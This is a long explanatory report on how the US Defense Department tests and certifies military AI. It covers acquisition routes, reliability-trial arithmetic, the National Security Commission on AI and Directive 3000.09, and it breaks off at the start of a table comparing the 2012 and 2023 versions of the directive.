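# Did the push to field AI quickly change how militaries test and certify it?

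## How militaries test and certify AI systems

Before armed forces use a new weapon, they test it, and officials then certify it, which means they accept in writing the risk of putting it into service. Since 2018, American officials have argued that the United States is in an artificial intelligence (AI) race with China and must field military AI faster. The question is whether that argument changed how the military tests and certifies AI, or only how its leaders talk.

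The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. These uses range from software that picks out objects in aerial video to automatic target recognition. Testers try to show that such a system meets its specification and does its job in real conditions, work they call test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The aim is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as intended in its expected use.

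### One drone, from prototype to fielding

The Army might, for example, want to buy a small attack drone with a camera that feeds pictures to an AI model. The maker trained the model on many thousands of images of vehicles. The drone flies to a search area and marks whatever the model classifies as a tank, and a soldier approves or refuses each strike.

Developmental testing comes first. The maker and the Army's program office fly the prototype to find and fix faults, such as a model that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank or a drone that loses track of its position when the sun is low. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes this stage as feedback on the design before production. The services have their own ranges and specialists for it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) records that the Air Force Test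 Center tests uncrewed aircraft. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, decides what to fix and when to go on to the next stage. An office under the Pentagon's research chief oversees the work, and the chief must approve the test strategy for some of the largest programs.

Live-fire testing checks whether the drone's warhead destroys its target and how well the system withstands attack. Testers start with components and work up to a complete, combat-loaded system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) lets the Secretary of Defense waive the full-system test if it is impractical and too expensive, but the Secretary must inform Congress and provide another plan for getting the evidence. Because AI systems can also be attacked without explosives, the Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has live-fire testers try data poisoning (corrupting the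 examples from which the model learns) and evasion (giving the trained model inputs designed to cause errors).

The drone's software will exchange data with military networks, so it needs an authority to operate, which is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running it there. Engineers probe the software for weaknesses and fix what they can, and the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) that the Pentagon had added a manual on cyber testing during development, which covers all its systems. An authority to operate covers only security, so a drone that is bad at finding tanks could still hold one.

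Military lawyers also conduct a legal review, asking whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target without striking indiscriminately. For an AI-guided drone, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results, because lawyers have little basis for judgment unless they know how often the model confuses buses with tanks. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon and the research organization MITRE, include both legal compliance and testing in their framework for AI assurance. If the drone could select and strike targets without a soldier approving each one, it might also need senior review before development and again before fielding under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

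In operational testing, the next step, an ordinary unit of soldiers uses the drone under jamming, in bad weather and against an opposing force that hides its vehicles. According to *Title 10 US Code*, a summary by the Pentagon's testing office, federal law calls for a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of equipment meant for "typical military users". The Army Test and Evaluation Command would run the test after the Army reviews the drone and certifies that it is ready. The maker's engineers stay away, except for any who would also support the drone in war.

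An acquisition official decides whether to field a system. In a traditional program, this is the milestone decision authority, who may be a Pentagon under secretary or a senior official of the service. The program manager must first collect the other certificates, such as those for safety, airworthiness and compatibility with other units' equipment. Testers advise on the decision but cannot veto it, and much of the history of weapons testing concerns what happens when their advice is unwelcome.

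### Why Congress created the operational testing office

A service that has spent years wanting a weapon has reasons to test it gently. Congress acted on that worry in 1983 by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge weapons tests independently of the programs. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1986 Congress strengthened the law to include live-fire testing, after the Army ran unrealistic survivability tests on its Bradley fighting vehicle. (POGO wrote to oppose a 2025 order that cut the office's staff by more than half, so this is a friend's account.)

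Specific legal rules support the office's independence. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section requires the President to tell Congress the reasons for removing a Director. The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter bars operational testing of a major program until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the testers get. Computer simulation alone cannot satisfy the operational testing requirement. After testing, the Director reports whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the Secretary of Defense receive identical reports.

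Production of a major weapon cannot go beyond a low initial rate until the congressional defense committees have received that report. The report need not be favorable, and the Pentagon still decides whether to proceed. The law does not stop the military from using a weapon before the final production decision, but in that case the Director must report as soon as practicable. The weapon's own budget pays for the tests, so a program manager who is short of money has a reason to want fewer of them.

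Those rules apply to major programs, and the imagined drone is probably too cheap to be one. The oversight list matters more for the drone. It names the programs whose test plans and results the operational testing office reviews. The Director can add smaller programs to the list or remove them.

### Four routes and the testing each requires

Before testing starts, the Army has to choose a purchasing route for the drone, and that choice largely determines what operational testing the drone will get.

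| Route | Pace | Operational testing | Who decides on fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional major program | About 12 years on average to a first capability | Full initial operational test before full-rate production | Milestone decision authority |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Two to five years | Operational demonstration | The service's acquisition executive, or a delegate |
| Urgent need | 2 to 24 months | Operational assessment, with the rest after deployment | A deployment authority, who must receive word of any deficiency |
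| Software | First use within a year, then updates at least yearly | Assessment or full initial test, depending on how critical the release is | The program's decision authority |

GAO calculated the 12-year figure in 2025 by averaging the expected schedules of 79 major programs. In 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing rules to emphasize speed, the same calculation gave 10 years.

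Congress created the middle tier in section 804 of the defense act for fiscal year 2016, which became law in November 2015. Its stated purpose was to develop prototypes quickly, "to demonstrate new capabilities and meet emerging military needs", and to field proven technology with little further development. Neither AI nor China appears in the text, which is reproduced on the Defense Acquisition University's *MTA Statutes & Policy* page. Officials began citing an AI race only in 2018, so the race can explain at most how later leaders used the middle tier. A year after creating it, Congress removed middle-tier programs from the legal definition of a major program, which also exempted them from the rule that delays production until initial operational testing is complete.

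In December 2024 Congress wrote the middle-tier acquisition route into the permanent U.S. Code. A middle-tier program manager may now seek an expedited waiver from any regulation that causes delay and adds little or no value to the program. After a service fields a system, it may also repeat five-year rounds of prototyping and fielding without limit.

Pentagon policy restores some of what Congress removed. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the operational testing office must approve the test strategy of any program on the oversight list before the program formally enters the middle-tier route. If the system will go straight into regular service afterwards, testers must run the demonstration as though it were a full initial operational test. On paper, a middle-tier drone could therefore face a test nearly as demanding as a fighter jet's. But the Pentagon can rewrite the instruction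 without asking Congress.

The urgent-need route is the one that most explicitly accepts less evidence to save time. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must find in writing that, for example, a gap in equipment has caused combat casualties or is likely to. A designated official may then waive laws and regulations on testing. The official cannot waive the urgent-need law itself, which requires an operational assessment under procedures that the Director sets, so some testing is still required. The same law forbids any rule that would make a deficiency found in the assessment the determining factor in whether to deploy. A commander facing an attack next month may reasonably want a drone that works only six times in ten, and the law allows its deployment if the people who make that decision know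 how often it fails. The Director can later use combat records to complete the evaluation.

Software moves in smaller steps under the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways* section, which calls for software to be shown useful within a year of the first spending and for new capabilities at least annually. The section leaves the Pentagon to tailor the role of developmental and operational testing. Service testers are supposed to follow the developer's automated tests as they run, including tests of versions that no unit will use, and to note what evidence is missing. The pathway also covers upgrades to software embedded in weapons, so the drone's AI model could follow this pathway while the airframe follows another.

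### What AI adds

All of these routes predate the current wave of military AI, and they suit a machine that stays roughly the same between the test range and the battlefield. Programmers write a conventional fire-control program line by line, so a tester can trace a wrong answer to a wrong instruction. A trained model instead derives its logic from patterns in its examples. According to the Department of Defense manual, such models often depend on their operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, and training twice on the same data may yield two different models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components".

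Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune it on another. Under the manual, operational testers keep an independent set that the developers never see, because a model can do well on familiar pictures without having learned anything general about tanks. That set should also include unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") cases, such as tanks under snow if the training pictures came from a desert, or tanks under a type of netting that nobody had photographed.

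Testers can misjudge a model even on familiar objects if the proportions in the test differ from those in the field. Suppose the drone's model catches 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it flags 475 tanks and 25 trucks, so 95% of its alarms are correct. Over a town with 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the same model flags 19 tanks and 49 other vehicles, so most of its alarms are false.

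Developers will want to retrain an AI system on new pictures whenever the enemy changes camouflage, and every update produces a somewhat different system from the one that passed the test. The general Department of Defense instruction requires testers to review whether earlier data are still valid after hardware or software changes. The AI manual also requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the model, and what retesting follows.

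The human operator is also part of the system being tested. If a drone's safety depends on a person refusing bad strikes, testers have to find out whether tired people under time pressure do refuse them. Under the manual, testers evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do and whether they recognize odd behavior in time to prevent harm. *Autonomous Systems*, the Department of War's developmental testing page on autonomy, describes the removal of human operators as a new challenge that calls for repeated evaluation as the system's abilities grow.

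### How many trials are enough

Showing that a system is reliable takes many trials. Suppose the Army wants to show that its drone succeeds on at least 90% of missions, and counts each full mission as one trial. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. For ten missions that is about 35%, so ten straight successes show rather little.

Testers who want 90% confidence must keep flying until that chance drops to 10% or less. In general they need reliability raised to the power *n* to be no greater than 1 − confidence, and solving for *n* gives:

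*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Demonstrating 90% reliability with 90% confidence requires 22 trials without a failure (−2.303 divided by −0.1054 is 21.9, rounded up). Demonstrating 99% reliability with 95% confidence requires 299 failure-free trials (−2.996 divided by −0.01005 is 298.1, rounded up), and 99.9% reliability with the same confidence requires 2,995.

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials required from 22 to 38, or from 299 to 473. A drone whose true reliability is exactly 99% has only about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. It would have to be about 99.9% reliable to pass three times in four. A program can therefore fail such a test with a good drone, which is one legitimate reason for program managers to dislike large tests.

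The formula holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Thirty flights on one clear afternoon over the same three parked tanks are far from independent, since whatever helps the model on the first flight helps it on all of them. If all 299 successes come from the desert, they support a claim only about performance in the desert. Simulation can easily add many more flights, but they are evidence only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces whatever would make the real drone fail. The statute sets no number of trials and leaves the Director to judge whether a major program's testing was "adequate."

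If the maker retrains the model every month and each version counts as a new system, the 99% claim requires 299 trials a month, or 3,588 a year, about ten flights a day. If the Army instead flew 25 a month and pooled the year's 300 clean results, it could make the claim only about the average of twelve versions, eleven of them already out of use. The newest version's own 25 clean flights would establish only about 89% reliability at 95% confidence.

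Testers can still use some of the evidence from earlier versions of a model. Engineers can rerun a fixed set of cases after each update to look for lost abilities, and statisticians can include earlier results but give them less weight (the Department of Defense instruction encourages such methods). Both approaches depend on an argument that the new model closely resembles the old one, and an independent reviewer has to check that argument.

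### Faster testing and weaker testing

Officials and their critics often treat faster testing and weaker testing as the same thing. Testing becomes weaker when less evidence supports the same claim. Ten crews who fly 299 varied missions in a week produce the same evidence as one crew that takes ten weeks. Cutting the missions from 299 to 22 also saves time, but the Army can then no longer claim 99% reliability. Testing can also be both slow and weak, if a program waits years for a range and then flies a dozen easy missions.

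Much of the delay comes from how testing is organized rather than from the number of trials. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers waited to learn about faults the testers had already seen. Sharing the data immediately would not reduce the evidence collected. GAO argues more broadly that testers should join a program early, test in repeated cycles and gather users' opinions throughout, as leading companies do. When developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, the separate final test can sometimes be smaller because the evidence already exists. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a MITRE briefing for the Pentagon, likewise argue that AI testing should be a process that starts at the beginning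 of the system's life cycle instead of a single event.

GAO's case for testing weapons the way some companies test their products is plausible, but it rests on a review of written policies and the documents of eight programs. GAO did not measure whether programs that test this way field better weapons sooner, and the companies it uses as models seldom have an enemy trying to defeat their products. It found these practices largely missing from Pentagon test policy for major and middle-tier programs, which receive most of the money. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

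### Five measures

An official who promises "speed" could mean any of this, from quicker paperwork to fewer test flights. Five kinds of evidence help to tell which, and they can be used to examine the history since 2018.

- What the rules say. Binding policy counts for more than advice. The Pentagon issued a Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, seven months later, a companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), but GAO treats such guidance as generally optional.
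- Who is exempt or holds a waiver. A strict rule means little if most AI programs take a route that avoids it, or if the operational testing office drops them from its oversight list.
- How many staff and how much money testing has. An office may keep every legal power and lack the people to read the test plans.
- What tests took place: how many trials, in what conditions, with which users, on which version of the model.
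- What the Pentagon publishes. Much of the evidence on weapons is classified, so a missing report does not prove a missing test. But when an office that used to publish its findings stops, Congress and outsiders lose their means of checking the other four.

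## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the fiscal year 2019 defense act, which became law on August 13, 2018, according to Chinascope, a site that follows Chinese affairs. The commission's task, as quoted by the news site HSToday, was "to consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of" AI. The commission could recommend changes but not make them.

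The commission had fifteen members. According to NSCAI, congressional committees nominated twelve, Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated two, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated one. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had run Google, and Robert Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes and investment firms.

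Four members therefore worked for companies that sell computing to the government, and the commission went on to recommend that the Pentagon build a common digital infrastructure. This is a reason to read its spending advice with some care. It is also a reason, though a weaker one, to doubt its advice on testing, because testing AI models at scale takes a lot of computing too.

### The race and the 2025 deadline

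Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the commission had already called adopting AI for defense "an urgent national imperative" in its interim report, and had justified viewing the technology in military terms by pointing to the choices of "our strategic competitors."

NSCAI's *Final Report* came out on March 1, 2021, and ran to more than 700 pages. In the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since World War II. They judged that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They concluded that the country "must act now to field AI systems," and warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years unless they adopted AI faster. The summary does not measure the gap between the two militaries.

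The commission gave the Pentagon until 2025 to reach "military AI readiness" and wanted it to set performance goals for readiness by the end of 2021. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the summary of the third chapter of its report, defines an AI-ready military as one whose troops have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software needed to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition doesn't require that the AI work, so a force could meet it with software that nobody had tested in realistic conditions. Anyone working to the 2025 deadline would have had to find a reason to test elsewhere in the report.

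The same chapter advised senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies." The passage is about leadership and organizational reform and does not mention testing, though a program manager who wanted to skip a test could quote it.

Readers mostly noticed the report's call for speed. FedScoop, which covers government technology, took its main message to be that the government needed to field AI fast. A critic in *The Nation* thought the commission was ramping up a military technology race with China.

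### What the commission asked for on testing

The seventh chapter of NSCAI's report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is about testing. It argues that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, officials and operators will avoid them, and Congress and the public will withdraw their support. The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people who depend more heavily on a system need stronger grounds for trusting it. They left it to the responsible officials to decide how much confidence is enough in each case.

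On TEVV, the commissioners found that the methods used for older systems could not give the necessary assurance and that agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness. "An entirely new type of TEVV will be needed," they wrote. They asked the Pentagon to do four things:

- Establish a TEVV framework, and a culture to go with it, that makes testing continuous.
- Make testing tools more widely available across the department.
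- Update or build test ranges for AI, including "virtual" ones, where real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" ones, where the people are simulated too.
- Restructure the processes behind its requirements for design, development and testing.

Because nobody yet knew how to do much of this well, the commission also called for more federal research on testing AI, making models robust against attack and measuring how people and AI systems perform together. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, provide and regularly update standards, metrics and tools. It said engineers should build systems that check their own inputs and outputs, and put them through "aggressive stress testing." It also wanted documentation to record what data developers used, how they tested the model and when a new setting calls for a retest.

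At the time, only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead for Responsible AI, while employees elsewhere in national security did such work part-time and as volunteers. The commission asked for a full-time senior lead in every department critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services, plus a standing body of experts to advise them. These officials would handle training, policy and procurement, which is useful but different from hiring people to run tests.

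The commissioners also asked for auditing and reporting requirements, channels for employees to raise concerns, and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk AI systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that they further requested third-party testing centers for national security AI that affects people in the United States.

### Its position on autonomous weapons

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the report's fourth chapter, is more favorable to existing practice. The commissioners judged that forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if engineers design and test them properly and a human authorizes their use. They argued that once a commander authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the later steps alone, while the commander remains accountable. They thought a weapon operating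 for a long time in a city where conditions are changing might need new authorization more often than one underwater or in space.

They also judged that existing Pentagon procedures were "capable of ensuring" that the United States would field safe and reliable autonomous weapons. Their main evidence was Directive 3000.09, which requires senior review and retesting after changes to a weapon's operating state. This judgment seems to conflict with the finding in chapter 7 that traditional testing gives too little assurance for AI. The two could both be true if the approval procedures were sound but the technical methods behind them were out of date, and the commissioners did refer readers from one chapter to the other. Even then, senior officials would have to rely on the results of those methods when deciding whether to approve a weapon.

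The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that governments had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, that inspectors could not verify compliance without access to the weapons' code, and that Russia and China would probably make empty promises. Instead, it recommended common standards of practice with allies, and talks with Russia and China on crisis stability in which American officials would stress the need for rigorous testing. It also wanted a clear public statement that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

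In this chapter, the commission warned that as AI becomes more important to winning battles, pressure could mount on states "to rapidly field new and untested systems and algorithms." It discussed that danger mainly as a foreign one, judging that Russia and China were likely to test their systems less rigorously than the United States tested comparable ones before fielding them. It cited Russian ground robots that had performed poorly in Syria. Its evidence about China was weaker, consisting of drone exports and the absence of any published equivalent of Directive 3000.09, though China may have a test policy that it keeps secret.

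Others thought the commissioners were too confident about autonomous weapons in general. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's view with that of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. A commentary in Just Security argued that the commission should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons could affect civilians, since the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target.

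### Did the commission propose weaker tests?

The commission does not seem to have asked the Pentagon to waive, shorten or drop any test. No such request appears in the executive summary, the chapter on autonomous weapons, or the commission's summaries of its chapters on warfare and justified confidence. The commissioners did want "more agile acquisition, budget, and oversight processes," and they wanted to restructure the processes behind test requirements. Either change could lead to lighter testing if the official carrying it out wanted that. But the proposal to restructure appears in a list of ways to strengthen test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI, and nothing near the call for more agile processes identifies test oversight as the problem.

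NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from January of that year, suggests how the commissioners weighed speed against testing. They borrowed a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry." All AI systems for military and intelligence use needed rigorous testing and safeguards, they wrote, and hurrying would be dangerous if it lost the public's confidence. But delay would push the risk onto the next generation of Americans, who might have to fight a modern adversary with old tools.

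The commission also did not ask for any fixed evidence, such as a minimum number of trials, before an AI system could be fielded. The review mechanism for high-risk systems came closest to such a requirement. The commission attached a date, 2025, to its demands for speed but not to most of its demands on testing.

### What became of the testing advice

The commission tried to turn its advice into law. According to NSCAI, its blueprints for action included draft legislative text and executive orders. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* reported that the commissioners would focus on getting proposals into the next defense act, to further the report's aim of staying ahead of China. Chapter 7 is harder to link to any particular section of law than to what the Pentagon did by policy.

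The testing framework drew the quickest response. In May 2021, two months after the report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a framework for testing and validation in a memorandum on Responsible AI. The framework would combine real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes a passage that gives the purpose as "trusted and trustworthy AI capabilities" and does not mention a race. The Responsible AI strategy and the 2023 reissue of Directive 3000.09 followed.

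Hicks might have thought of this without the commission. Scharre recounts that in 2019, in a study ordered by Congress, RAND Corporation researchers told the Pentagon that its testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications." Since several groups recommended the same thing, the commission can claim only part of the credit for the result.

Practice changed more slowly. In August 2024, more than three years after the memorandum, the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) still urged the Pentagon to move to continuous testing. The Pentagon had asked the board, a panel of advisers, for ways to make testing faster and more efficient. In February 2025, the Department of Defense published its optional guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The official rationale was to avoid costly rework and keep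 designs in line with what users need. In December 2025, GAO found that testing in repeated cycles was among the practices largely missing from Pentagon test policy.

The Pentagon partly adopted the advice on shared tools. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's chief AI office (CDAO), describes free-standing software libraries for testing models and a platform for organizations without their own infrastructure. One tool alters images or other data to check whether a model still performs well, and another looks for mislabeled examples. These tools help testers measure how well a model recognizes trucks, for example, but testing a whole drone also requires a simulated enemy, terrain and weather. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was still asking the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools so that programs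 would stop building their own.

Test ranges fared worst. An August 2023 report described by Inside Defense found that some systems needed capabilities that no national range had. In July 2025 the White House's AI plan proposed a new proving ground for AI and autonomy, citing the Pentagon's "unique operational needs" and a broader aim of "global AI dominance." In this case, at least, officials used the race to argue for more testing capacity. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the first step would be to scope the proving ground's technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. Officials therefore still had to decide what to build more than four years after the commission asked for new or updated ranges, and in the year of the commission's own readiness deadline.

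### Does racing erode testing, or does testing win the race?

Critics were already objecting to race talk before the final report. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, named the commission among those promoting an arms race approach and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation with China. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, made the argument most relevant to testing. He wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe AI into use, not that a country would fall behind.

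Scharre's 2021 article criticizes the phrase "AI arms race." By one scholarly definition, military spending grows by more than 10% a year in an arms race, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, which is far too little to qualify. He feared a race to field AI, in which each military accepts more risk because it expects its rival to field first. He did not think this was inevitable, because armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want equipment that works.

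Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy does not prevent shoddy testing, because a program can move slowly through one stage and cut corners in the next. One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane. During development, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which GAO blamed on schedule pressure. The same effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Another example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment.

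The cases are good evidence that schedule pressure leads programs to cut tests. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a race between countries, because Scharre does not show that fear of a rival caused either decision. The V-22's program manager blamed a funding deadline. If ordinary budget pressure can lead to such harmful cuts without a race, reduced testing in an AI program will not by itself show that talk of China was responsible.

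In October 2020, Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser, and Gabrielle Chefitz published "Building Trust through Testing" through the consulting firm WestExec Advisors. According to a summary of the same title by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they argued that a robust system for testing AI would increase trust in it and so speed up its deployment. On this view, the Pentagon was slow partly because its test methods did not suit machine learning. The three recommended research with industry and universities, a framework for matching testing to risk, and a body in the Secretary of Defense's office to coordinate testing. CSET also reported that at the paper's launch, Flournoy called for "red-teaming," in which testers play an adversary who poisons data or tries to make a system malfunction.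 Haines asked whether the Pentagon could meet high standards in a way that "promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it."

The commission's chapter on confidence relies on much the same reasoning, which assumes that people refuse weapons they have no good reason to trust. Sometimes they do, but the Pentagon continued with the V-22 after four crashes in development had killed 30 people. Leaders may also come to trust a system because a vendor's demonstration went well, or because they think they would otherwise have nothing.

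The two sides agreed on most of what to do. Scharre endorsed the recommendations of both Flournoy's group and the commission, and welcomed Hicks's memorandum. He thought better testing would make AI more effective as well as safer. But he and Flournoy's group disagreed about how leaders would behave when a test threatened a deadline. Her group hoped leaders would pay for better testing because it would get them usable systems sooner, while Scharre feared they would field systems first and test them later, if at all. He later told TIME that his concern about accidents was a minority view in national security circles, where staying ahead of competitors tends to come first.

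Neither side set out what evidence would prove it wrong, but their arguments imply different answers on each of the five measures.

| Measure | If racing erodes testing | If testing speeds adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fielding deadlines bind, while advice on testing AI stays optional | Programs must produce AI-specific test evidence before fielding |
| Exemptions and waivers | More AI programs escape full testing, especially those that leaders justify by pointing to China | Few programs need exemptions, because testing fits their schedules |
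| Staff and money | Testing capacity shrinks, or falls behind spending on AI | Testing capacity grows along with spending on AI |
| Tests | Programs skip planned trials or field systems before the results are in | Testers start earlier, and well-tested systems reach units sooner and stay in use |
| Publication | Less evidence reaches Congress and the public | Programs share results, because evidence is what earns trust |

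Speeches about the importance of testing and a new guidebook are consistent with both views. Programs such as Replicator, the drone effort that Hicks announced in 2023, are a better test because their leaders promised large numbers by a fixed date and named China as the reason. If Scharre is right, testing should have suffered more in such programs than in comparable ones without the deadline. If Flournoy and her colleagues are right, the programs that tested most thoroughly should have been among the quickest to get working systems to soldiers.

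## New testing rules for military AI, 2021–2024

If fear of falling behind China was weakening testing, the Pentagon's written rules might show it. Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon published a Responsible AI strategy, rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons and issued a manual on the operational testing of AI. The autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, is the oldest of the three and was first issued about six years before the argument about an AI race with China.

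### Directive 3000.09 in 2012

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. The Army's imaginary drone is semi-autonomous because it waits for a soldier to approve each strike.

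The directive bans neither kind. It requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but leaves "appropriate" undefined. It doesn't require a "human in the loop," a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

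The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required realistic developmental and operational tests for both kinds of weapon. Testers had to look for emergent behavior, which is unplanned and appears only in a complex environment. If engineers changed the weapon after its initial operational test, testers had to check that its critical safety features still worked. They also had to test any new operating state, such as a new search mode on the drone.

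Some autonomous weapons also needed approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its acquisition chief and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before fielding. The first review covered the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second covered the test results and whether operators had adequate training and could understand the controls. These reviews were in addition to ordinary testing.

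Three groups of weapons did not need senior review. The first was semi-autonomous weapons, and the second was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The third was supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets.

### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

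In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet had to put any weapon through senior review. The outlet's 2023 article *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* repeated the statement and gave two possible explanations: no program had the traits that trigger a review, or any program that did had received a waiver.

There are less dramatic explanations too. The directive does not cover laboratory work and field experiments, and in 2023 the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that stage. Some officials may also have steered clear of the process. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders read the directive as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons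 Policy*, adds that program offices did not know where to apply, and that no step in the purchasing process made them ask whether a weapon needed review. (Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he is partly criticizing his own work.)

The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. At a briefing on January 30, 2023, an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (Vincent, 2023) reports that the Pentagon gave a similar answer in October about systems that had completed or were undergoing review. Neither reply confirms or rules out that any weapon had been reviewed. Congress may know more, because according to the Congressional Research Service, the defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous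 weapons through 2029. The public still can't tell whether senior review has ever delayed, changed or stopped a weapon.

### Why the Pentagon reissued the directive

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that it was reissued on January 25, 2023, because the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. "The release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy," he said. His explanation is supported by the 2012 version, which had an expiry date of November 21, 2022.

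Other official accounts give more reasons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites changes in the department and "changes in the world," and quotes Hicks on dramatic advances in technology. A Pentagon news story, reposted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), cites changes in the security environment. That is about as close as these statements come to the race argument, and they don't name China.

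Officials reopened the text because of a deadline, but that doesn't explain the changes they made. Horowitz called the changes "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and said the department wanted to clear up confusion about its policy. This account fits most, but not all, of the edits.

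### What changed in January 2023

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
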